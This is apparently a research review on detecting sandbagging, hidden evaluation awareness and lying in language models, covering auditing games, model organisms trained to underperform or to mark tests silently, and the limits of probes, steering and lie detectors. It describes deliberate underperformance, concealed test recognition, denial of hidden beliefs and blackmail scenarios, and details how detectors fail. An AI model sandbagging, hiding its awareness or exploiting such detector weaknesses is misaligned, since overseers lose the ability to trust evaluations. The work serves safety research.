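The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the auditing game. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had made them. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two and a half right on average.

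Reading transcripts failed because Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, had learned to make the same kinds of mistakes as a smaller model. The blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It also gave a 95 percent chance that Yew, a harmless model, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so the team overestimated its abilities. Changing the prompt was no more reliable, because unrelated prompts sometimes improved harmless models as much as sandbagging ones.

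Probes that the blue team built from honest and dishonest instructions did better, with clearly higher scores on Cedar across many tasks. The scores fell when the researchers supplied the password after the game, and not simply because Cedar then gave more correct answers. But the probes missed Oak, the other sandbagging model, and double negatives caused false positives. In tic-tac-toe, the probes gave Cedar higher deception scores when it played well than when it blundered. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, which was reasonable given what it could check at the time.

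Training worked best. In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune each model on one correct solution to a test question. This exposed Cedar, and later analysis showed that it would also have exposed Oak if the team had found time to try it. However, the same training raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, because a developer can train every model this way without knowing which ones are sandbagging.

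That approach requires correct solutions to train on. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) tested training with only a weaker model as supervisor. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's solutions followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99 percent of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Neither step was reliable alone. A summary from MATS, a fellowship programme, adds that the model must not be able to distinguish training from deployment. Otherwise it could do well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

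### Showing ability and showing intent

Hidden ability is easier to confirm than a lie because the model can demonstrate it. If a perturbed model solves problems it failed before, an evaluator can check the solutions without knowing what the model believes. The main alternative explanation, that the perturbation supplied the ability, is hardly possible for the vectors in *Deep causal transcoding*. The search did not use correct answers, and choosing one vector out of 512 conveys at most nine bits (2⁹ = 512), far too little to teach a model mathematics. An evaluator has no equivalent check for a lie. If steering makes a model admit that a used car has been in an accident, the admission may reflect what the model believed all along, or the steering may have produced it.

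Training weakens the argument because it can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal hidden ones. In the auditing game, training on one example raised Oak's score on a set of hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. In tic-tac-toe, most of the models scored nearly perfectly after training on a single game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves from that game. An evaluator therefore has to check that the training example doesn't contain the answer to the test.

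A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Tan and colleagues' edit failed against some locks even though the models still had the hidden abilities, and a weak result from noise or steering is equally consistent with a model that has no hidden abilities.

Finding a hidden ability doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose. In one of the 2024 experiments, a small Qwen model answered arithmetic questions directly, as its prompt encouraged, and got 11 percent right. Seven of 32 vectors made it write out its working, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63 percent. The model had an unused ability, but nobody had trained it to underperform and there was no sign that it was trying to. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could also cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example by trying to erase dangerous knowledge with training that only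 suppresses it.

Even when a model organism is built to sandbag, it is unclear whether the model intends to underperform. A member of the red team planned Cedar's low scores. Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model unless it saw a password, and it may not represent itself as underperforming. Taylor and colleagues place such models somewhere between harmless models whose full abilities evaluators have failed to elicit and models that scheme.

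Evidence of intent would have to come from how performance changes with the model's incentives. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests this with harmless data-analysis questions, which the prompt describes as measuring whether the model could falsify research results. The prompt also says that the model has answered ten correctly, that models with more than ten correct answers will have abilities removed, and that it must score low on the current question to remain deployed. A model that does worse when it believes this has shown a tendency to sandbag, but this doesn't show that it sandbagged on any earlier test. A lower score could also have a more innocent explanation, because the model might read "needs to score low" as an instruction.

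## Which methods detect silent test recognition when compared on one model?

The evidence so far doesn't show which kind of method best detects evaluation awareness, because research groups used different models, prompts and labels. Few of the labels recorded whether a model had recognised a particular prompt as a test. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues compared probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles on one model, which they had trained to signal when it recognised a test. None of the methods predicted the signal reliably.

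### A model that marks the tests it recognises

The researchers started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They wanted it to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and never to discuss the evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The presence or absence of this marker would then label each response.

For the first stage of training, GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents about an invented company, Guild AI. In these documents, the company's X100 models put § in their answers when they recognise an evaluation. Training Qwen to predict this text taught it the rule as a fact about X100 models, without showing it which prompts counted as evaluations. Afterwards, Qwen used the marker but also deliberated about it. On a sample of eight data sets, words like "marker" appeared in 55 percent of its reasoning traces.

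The second stage removed the deliberation. The researchers collected the model's responses to ten benchmarks and to real users' messages from WildChat. They kept the benchmark responses that contained the marker and the WildChat responses that didn't, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro delete any talk of evaluations or of the marker. They trained the model on 5,000 of these edited responses, and then trained it on pairs of responses to prefer the edited version. In half the pairs, the rejected response also used the marker wrongly, leaving it out of a benchmark answer or adding it to a chat answer.

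This second stage could have taught the model to put the marker on anything that looks like a benchmark. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only responses in which the model had already used the marker as intended, but they still had to check what the marker meant.

### What the marker tracks

In the main experiments, the system prompt identified the model as part of the X100 series. With this prompt, the trained model used the marker in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 14.8 percent of answers to WildChat messages and 5.0 percent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original Qwen model used it in less than 1 percent of answers on every data set. The trained model's reasoning mostly did not mention testing. An AI judge read the reasoning behind 714 answers that contained the marker and found 93 cases where it described the question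 as looking like a test and 4 where it raised the possibility that the user was testing the model.

The most convincing check added the sentence "You are not currently being evaluated" to the system prompt without changing the questions. The marker rate fell below 1 percent on every data set, including a drop from 99.7 to 0.1 percent on MMLU. A model that was only responding to the multiple-choice format would have kept using the marker. Telling the model that it was undergoing a capability evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 94.3 percent, which is less surprising because some of the training examples contained the same statement. Telling the model that an enterprise customer was using it had little effect, and the MMLU rate was still 98.3 percent. The researchers point out that a deployed model can also be under evaluation.

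In these checks the prompt tells the model its situation. To study cases where the model has to infer it, Donnelly and colleagues compared the trained model's use of the marker with the original Qwen's reasoning on the same 3,176 prompts. The trained model used the marker on 72.4 percent of the prompts where Qwen had remarked that the question looked like a test item, compared with 16.5 percent of the others. It used the marker on 10.6 percent of the prompts where Qwen had suspected that the user wanted to test it, compared with 23.7 percent of the others.

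The marker therefore depends more on whether a prompt looks like an exam question than on whether the model suspects the user's intent. But that suspicion matters more in safety testing, because a model that thinks someone is checking its conduct has a reason to behave well. On Triggers, a set of harmful tasks edited to hint at a test, the original Qwen voiced such suspicions in 27 percent of its reasoning traces, while the trained model used the marker on 4.8 percent of prompts. If the trained model sometimes had the same suspicion but left out the marker, the labels would count those cases as unaware, and a detector that caught them would be marked wrong. In simulated office scenarios where a model can resort to blackmail, the marker rate was 0.4 percent even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so the label doesn't work there at all.

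Chance also affects the labels. The researchers used one response per prompt because the marker rate on each benchmark barely changed across eight samples. But the rate could stay stable even if different prompts got the marker each time. If all 200 prompts sampled from EvalAwareBench, a benchmark of requests with removable test cues, had the same 11.9 percent chance of getting the marker, the overall rate would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.9. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, compared with an observed 1.1. The labels on BBH therefore seem to depend mostly on the prompt, while much of the variation on EvalAwareBench could be chance. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the labels are partly random, that would limit the score of any method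 that reads the model before it answers.

### How the three methods compared

The researchers built every method on the original Qwen and applied it to the trained model, so no method had information about what the marker meant. They took activations at 11 points, from the first token of the user's message to 16 tokens into the answer, and used only those from before the marker appeared. Each AUC measures how well a method separates responses that would contain the marker from those that wouldn't. Four benchmarks had enough responses of both kinds.

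Four of the ten probes came from paired prompts. One used Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, another used four of those pairs, and the other two used a single pair each, such as "You are not currently being evaluated" paired with "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation". The researchers trained the other six with labels, using passages where, according to the AI judge, the original Qwen was about to remark on a test. The 22 Jacobian-lens readouts added up the probabilities of words on different lists. The oracle answered the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

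All three methods worked best at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUCs at that point for the best readout of each kind and for the 16 pairs.

| Benchmark | 16 prompt pairs | Best probe | Best Jacobian-lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
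| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Results varied widely between benchmarks, which the medians don't show. The best probe, one of the six trained on judged remarks, worked fairly well on two of the four benchmarks and no better than guessing on the other two. Its median of 0.661 is the average of its middle two scores, 0.527 and 0.794. No method did better than chance on Triggers. The best Jacobian-lens readout subtracted a list of deployment words, such as "customer" and "production", from a list of test words, such as "benchmark" and "graded".

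The best evidence that the methods detect something comes from WildChat, where the lens readout scored between 0.80 and 0.83 whether the model was given no system prompt, the X100 prompt or the deployment statement. However, people sometimes paste exam questions into a chatbot, and a readout that detected only the format of those questions would also score well. On MMLU, where every question has the same format, the same readout scored 0.530 without a system prompt. Comparing the readout with a classifier given only the text of the WildChat messages would help to show whether it detects more than format.

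The four directions from paired prompts did worst, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all scored below 0.5 on WildChat. Yet adding the direction from the 16 pairs to six layers raised how often the marker appeared on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate on EvalAwareBench from 11.7 to 0.2 percent. The researchers did not compare it with random directions. Disturbance alone would not easily explain why adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, although the two tests used different layers.

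A direction can be good for steering but bad for detection. Suppose the average score along the direction is 0.1 higher for prompts that will get the marker, while differences in topic and length move scores by as much as 3 either way. The score is then almost useless for predicting the marker, but adding 5 along the direction still pushes every prompt strongly towards "evaluation". *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result on another model organism. Steering along a direction for the context made the model act more as it does under evaluation, without a matching rise in remarks about being tested.

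### Scores that look better than they are

The highest scores in the study come from an artefact of how the prompts begin. BBH prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. When the model has read only the first word of a message, its activations are identical for every prompt that starts with that word. Any score that differs between "Answer" and "Make" will therefore separate the markers almost perfectly, in a direction set by chance. This explains why, at that position, the best probe had an AUC of 0.979 and the best lens readout had 0.975, while a lens readout based on Anthropic's two words, "fictional" and "simulation", had 0.022.

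The first word probably indicates the task type, which the model may well use to decide whether it is being tested. But a detector that succeeds for this reason will not work on other prompts. The artefact may also affect later positions, since the task type still influences the activations at the end of the prompt. Without BBH, the medians of the best readouts would be 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

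Choosing the best readouts by their results on the test benchmarks also inflated the scores. The highest median of any probe was 0.687, at the first word of the user's message. The model hadn't read the question by then, so the result can't reflect recognition of it. The researchers disregarded this result, but anyone choosing by score alone would have picked it.

Donnelly and colleagues tested 12 neutral directions, with the same choice of layers as the probes, to estimate how much luck can contribute. At the end of the prompt, these directions averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. This comparison slightly disadvantages the probe, because the researchers calculated the percentile separately for each benchmark, so different neutral directions could produce the high scores on different benchmarks. But the probe also benefited from being the best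 of ten. Its median is therefore little evidence that it detects test recognition in general, although its score on WildChat may still be real.

The oracle shows the same effect more clearly, because the researchers could compare it with a copy of Qwen that had no oracle training. They tried 18 readouts, which differed in layer, wording and the order of the options. When each model used its own best readout, the oracle scored 0.632 and the untrained copy 0.580, a benefit of 0.05 from the training. When both used the oracle's best readout, the untrained copy scored 0.362, so the benefit appeared to be 0.27. Reversing the untrained copy's answers on that readout would have raised its score to 0.638, slightly above the oracle's, but only someone with the labels would know to reverse them.

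Even the remaining 0.05 might come from text inversion rather than from reading the model's beliefs. Bauer and colleagues warn of this problem, in which an oracle recovers the input text from the activation. The oracle could then use that text to classify whether the prompt looked like a test.

Only one of these lens results came from a readout chosen in advance, so selection on the test data could not have inflated it. That readout, based on Anthropic's two words, had a median of 0.531 on the trained Qwen, far below the 0.853 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. The models and labels differ, so the gap has several possible causes.

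### Possible reasons for the weak results

The paired prompts may have failed because the marker is biased towards exam questions. Most of the pairs contrast a real user with an evaluator, which has more to do with the purpose of the conversation than with how a question looks. That mismatch can't explain the weak results of the probes trained on remarks that a question looked like a test item. Those probes matched the target, but their medians at the end of the prompt were still only 0.642 and 0.477.

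Alternatively, training may have changed the model's representations, so that directions from the original Qwen no longer fit. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports this effect for its probes, which fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map between the old and new activations for the same inputs, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Donnelly and colleagues' training also changed Qwen's behaviour considerably. For example, the median length of its reasoning and answer on WildChat fell from 3,728 tokens to 870.

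Other evidence suggests that probes can still work after much heavier training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to eight successors, some of which had been trained on 800,000 examples selected with a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Geometry helps explain why the change was so small: a probe that points exactly along the old direction still picks up cos 30°, or 87 percent, of a difference that has rotated by 30 degrees.

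Where the activations are read may matter more. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of each prompt, with no chat formatting after them. Donnelly and colleagues got their best results from the formatting that follows the prompt, where the model is about to respond. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared these two kinds of position, using probes for a text's authorship. Probes on the text's own tokens transferred between the base and final models with little loss. At the last position before the answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version of a model found less information after post-training in four of six model families, so training a new probe would not fully solve the problem.

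In the marker-trained Qwen, steering with a direction from the original model still changed how often the marker appeared, which is evidence against a complete mismatch. Two more tests could distinguish the explanations. Mapping the trained model's activations back onto the original's would correct for a shift without using any labels. Training a linear probe on the marker itself would show how well a linear probe can detect it. If that probe also scored about 0.66, the base-model methods would be doing as well as a linear probe can, and the problem would be the labels or the position.

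### Results from other model organisms

Montoya, Haskins and Adams reported more encouraging results with a different organism in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They used models trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often under evaluation than in deployment. They resampled the models' reasoning until their check found no remarks about being tested. Type hints remained more common under evaluation, by 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Probes built from non-coding contrasts between evaluation and deployment also worked on the coding responses, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

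These scores are higher than most in Donnelly and colleagues' comparison, but the task is easier. Montoya and colleagues contrasted evaluation contexts with deployment contexts, which can differ in many ways that a probe could use. Donnelly and colleagues instead tested which prompts within one benchmark the model had recognised. The probes also did better on Nemotron, whose behaviour hardly depended on the context, than on Qwen, whose behaviour depended on it heavily. This suggests that the probes detect the context itself, and not necessarily the recognition that changes the model's behaviour. Readings from a coding response may also include the type hints, whereas Donnelly and colleagues stopped their readings before the marker.

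*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found a weakness closer to the one in the marker study. Its probes detected sandbagging with an AUC of 0.89 when the text could contain evidence of it, such as an instruction or a remark in the reasoning. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUC was 0.51. For biased answers, the AUCs were 0.74 and 0.58. Probes trained on a model's remarks about tests could have the same problem, because they may detect that the model is about to mention a test, and the marker-trained Qwen has learned not to mention tests.

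Donnelly and colleagues used one model and one training recipe, and say that repeating the study on others would make it more robust. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the recipe can matter a great deal. They used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still greatly affected how well oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens found the quirk from the activations. No ranking of the training methods held across all the quirks and techniques, but quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into the model's original preference training, and usually much harder when the model had learned them from another model's answers. The marker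 study used invented documents followed by edited responses, and another recipe could change both the scores and the order of the three methods.

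## What can stand in for ground truth when checking a direction?

The marker in the trained Qwen model labelled each response, but only because researchers had trained the model to produce it. Even then, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, if a model signals its awareness, that awareness is not entirely hidden. With an ordinary model, researchers need other evidence. They can make a situation more or less like a test and see whether a detector's readings change accordingly, try the detector on models whose beliefs they have checked, steer the model with the direction, or compare several detectors. Any of these can expose a bad detector, but it is harder to show that a detector is good, because something other than deception or test recognition can often produce the same results.

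### Changing how test-like a situation is

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the readings from their natural language autoencoder moved in the predicted direction.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript and generated a description for each. They flagged the transcript if an AI grader found at least one description that referred to a test, such as "this is a safety evaluation context". Descriptions that only mentioned an exam-like format did not count. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

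They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The method flagged two of 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions (4 percent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took 4 percent as a rough noise level. The flagged share was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

This is good evidence for the evaluations with high readings but weak evidence for those just above 5 percent. With 50 coding sessions, the true background rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Small grader errors also add up, because one positive description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts.

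For the second change, the researchers steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. Two of the six were knowledge tests on which the model never mentioned evaluation. If the readings had not changed, that would have been evidence against the method. But the autoencoder reads the same activations that the researchers altered, so it may have described the added content whether or not the model's belief changed.

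For the third change, Claude rewrote the user prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, but several of the differences were within the noise, and some readings were too low to fall much further.

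These results make it unlikely that the readings are unrelated to tests. They do less to rule out a detector of exam format, which would also give higher readings on benchmarks than on real use, and lower readings after the chemistry question became a casual message. Devbunova's probe classified real users' messages as evaluations once they had a benchmark's format, and Devbunova warns that monitoring with such probes can create false confidence. A stricter experiment would change what the model believes about its situation without changing the question, as the sentence denying an evaluation did for the marker-trained Qwen. Researchers can also vary format and context separately, as Devbunova did for a second probe.

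Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that their readings are not calibrated. A reading of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the readings were lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. The 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an open mention of a test did not show awareness. The researchers therefore recommend using the readings to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how often the model is suspicious.

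### Testing detectors on models with checked beliefs

Cooney surveyed seven families of model organisms that other researchers had used to study lie detection and auditing, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many started from Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. Without any special training, it produced false confessions to four hidden behaviours in 17.5 to 20 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two Qwen models.

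Collections of prompted lies can also have unreliable labels. One data set pressures models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects and labels those answers as lies. When Cooney had another model check the answer key, the model disagreed with it on 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the honest answers. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers that the key marked as wrong.

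Even a deliberate wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B an early version of this kind of question, in which the user asks for a single letter and says a correct answer would help make a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to make the user believe the answer would not normally add this explanation, although a weaker model might be trying to deceive and be unable to avoid adding a disclaimer.

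Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether deceptive behaviour depends on what the other party believes. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. The same check could distinguish a model that adapts its story to a suspicious user from one that repeats a trained response.

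They also considered five ways to avoid the labelling problem:

- looking for known falsehoods instead of intent to deceive;
- taking labels from the model's written reasoning;
- training a known belief into a model;
- studying behaviour that arises naturally;
- hoping that detectors trained on simple cases will work on harder ones.

Smith and colleagues think all five are useful, but researchers using any of them still need to establish what a model believes. Detectors trained on simple cases may well generalise to harder ones, for instance, but nobody can confirm this without trusted examples of the harder cases. If researchers train a belief into a model and it also learns to deny that belief, its answers no longer show whether the training worked. Smith and colleagues see promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says about itself.

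Cooney's study, which the UK AI Security Institute published in June 2026, builds models with beliefs of this kind. It uses 13 model organisms based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some believe the user is a particular gender (female or male) but deny knowing it when asked. Others invent academic citations or deliberately fail mathematics questions in English, and deny doing so.

To make them, Cooney wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour and collected the original model's responses, with another model making small edits for consistency. Cooney then trained the model on these responses without the instructions. To check the beliefs, Cooney discarded any response from the trained models whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the training data had included reasoning too, so a model might have learned to write such sentences without holding the belief. Cooney therefore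 tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered indirectly, such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models showed the intended belief in 60 percent of such cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent with Qwen 3.6. A model could hold the belief without showing it every time, because many of these tasks have good answers that don't depend on the user's gender. On 94 percent of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

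Cooney then asked each model about its hidden behaviour and, as a control, about behaviours it didn't have, and tested how well four detectors separated the lies from the honest answers. The first is a probe built from honest and deceptive instructions, following Apollo's method. The second, the "Did-You-Lie" probe, reads the activation as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-no questions. The fourth is an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning. Only the Apollo-style probe is label-free in the sense used here, because training the Did-You-Lie probe and the unrelated-questions detector requires known lies.

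The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
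| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUC was 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from other answers. Much of the failure came from the threshold. Cooney had set it so that 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests would be flagged, and it did not suit the new conversations.

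Cooney also checked whether the training or the type of lie was responsible, by giving the instructions about the user's gender to a Qwen model without the fine-tuning. The Apollo-style probe also scored 0.50 on this model, so it failed on this type of lie even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the trained model. On ordinary prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlations between accuracy and general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Nobody has shown that this trend holds for trained lies.

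The AI judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney had checked these models' beliefs by reading their reasoning, which favours a detector that also reads it. The judge was barely better than guessing on prompted lies from Llama-3.3-70B (0.53), which doesn't write out its reasoning in the same way.

This is an example of a more general circularity. Proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so any collection of proven lies contains only lies that some method can detect. A detector that fails on such a collection has a real weakness, but one that passes may still miss lies that leave no trace in the reasoning or other behaviour. Cooney concludes that current detectors may help as one tool among several, but cannot justify, for example, 95 percent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

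Results can also change with the type of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) gave simulated auditors different levels of access to four language models. More access to the models' internals did not always improve detection of lie types absent from an auditor's training data. A detector should therefore be tested on several types of checked lie, including some that its designers didn't use when choosing its layer or threshold.

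### Steering and detection can favour different directions

A direction that steers a model well can be a poor detector. This was true of one direction from paired prompts in the marker-trained Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for steering is usually not the best for detection.

They compared a range of directions between the difference in means and a direction designed to separate two groups as cleanly as possible. If Δ is the difference in means and Σ describes how activations vary within each group, the directions are

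*w*(λ) = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ, divided by its own length,

where *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the result is almost the same as the difference in means. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to any part of the activation that varies a lot within the groups.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and the difference in means between the two groups is (3, 1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 0.25. With λ = 0, dividing each difference by its variance gives (0.33, 4), so the best detector relies almost entirely on the second number. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its AUC is 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the difference in means. But if the later layers use only the first number, the best detector is the worse direction for steering, because a push of length 1 along it changes that number by only 0.08,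 compared with 0.95 along the difference in means.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and on positive or negative sentiment, using labelled examples and three models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, to allow for general disturbance. The best detectors had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the difference in means.

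Across ten layers in each model, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that detected best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The gap between the two varied by concept. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly. The in-between direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering.

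The study didn't test deception, but its explanation applies to any concept whose activations vary in ways that have little effect on behaviour. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a direction influences the model, but it is little guide to how often the direction would miss a lie or raise a false alarm. A direction that steers poorly may still be a good detector.

The same study shows why steering needs a control with equal side effects. The researchers steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction with the same effect on neutral text. Stronger random pushes also affected inconsistent answers much more than consistent ones. A behaviour already close to changing may therefore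 respond to any disturbance. This could account for some of the rise in blackmail when researchers removed words such as "fake" from Claude's activations.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

It seems natural to trust detectors more when several of them flag the same transcripts. Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which doctors have several imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to diagnose it. Dawid and Skene developed a method for estimating each source's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between sources, and Hui and Walter worked out when diagnostic tests provide enough information to do this.

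Let *s* be the share of transcripts that contain a lie. For each detector, let *J* be the share of lies it flags minus the share of honest transcripts it flags. A perfect detector has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses has a *J* of 0. Suppose that the detectors make their errors independently, both among the lies and among the honest transcripts. The covariance between two detectors is how often both raise an alarm, minus how often they would do so if their alarms were unrelated. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, give a formula that amounts to

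covariance of detectors 1 and 2 = *s*(1 − *s*)*J*₁*J*₂.

For example, suppose that half of the transcripts contain lies. Three detectors have covariances of 0.12 for detectors 1 and 2, 0.10 for 1 and 3, and 0.075 for 2 and 3. Dividing each by *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25, gives

*J*₁*J*₂ = 0.48, *J*₁*J*₃ = 0.40 and *J*₂*J*₃ = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *J*₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so *J*₁ is 0.8. Then *J*₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and *J*₃ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. If detector 1 flags half of all the transcripts, we can work out without any labelled transcripts that it catches 90 percent of the lies and flags 10 percent of the honest transcripts.

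It does need a value for *s*. If only 20 percent of the transcripts contained lies, the same covariances would give *J* values of 1, 0.75 and 0.625. In principle, three detectors are enough to estimate *s* as well. Their eight possible patterns of alarms give seven independent counts once the total is fixed, and there are seven unknowns (*s* and two error rates for each detector). *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains this for medical tests.

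Two detectors can be enough if researchers have two groups of transcripts with different shares of lies. According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, this version of Hui and Walter's method assumes that each test performs equally well in both groups. A detector that is sensitive to format would break this assumption if the groups were benchmark questions and real chats, which would be an obvious choice for evaluation awareness.

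The sign is also ambiguous, as in Contrast-Consistent Search. Values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 would produce the same covariances, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most of the detectors are better than guessing.

### When detectors share their mistakes

The calculation fails when errors are not independent. Suppose detectors 2 and 3 both tend to flag harmless fiction, which raises their covariance from 0.075 to 0.12. The same steps now give *J* values of 0.63, 0.76 and 0.63. Detector 1 is still the best of the three, but it now appears worse than detector 2.

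When medical tests make the same errors, it is often because they measure the same substance in the blood or work in a similar way, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. If all the tests tend to share errors, the method overestimates their accuracy. Three detectors can't reveal this problem, because seven unknowns can fit seven counts exactly. Four detectors give 15 counts and nine unknowns, so researchers can test whether adding correlated errors to the model improves the fit. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes this check for laboratory tests.

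Adding a fourth detector doesn't help if all four track the wrong thing. Suppose three detectors of evaluation awareness actually respond to exam format, and their errors about format are independent. The calculation will again give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, but these numbers measure how well the detectors pick up format. If 75 percent of the prompts the model recognises as tests have an exam format, and so do 25 percent of the others, the true *J* values for test recognition are half as large, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. If format has nothing to do with recognition, they are zero. The method finds whatever hidden state the detectors have in common, and the researchers choose its name.

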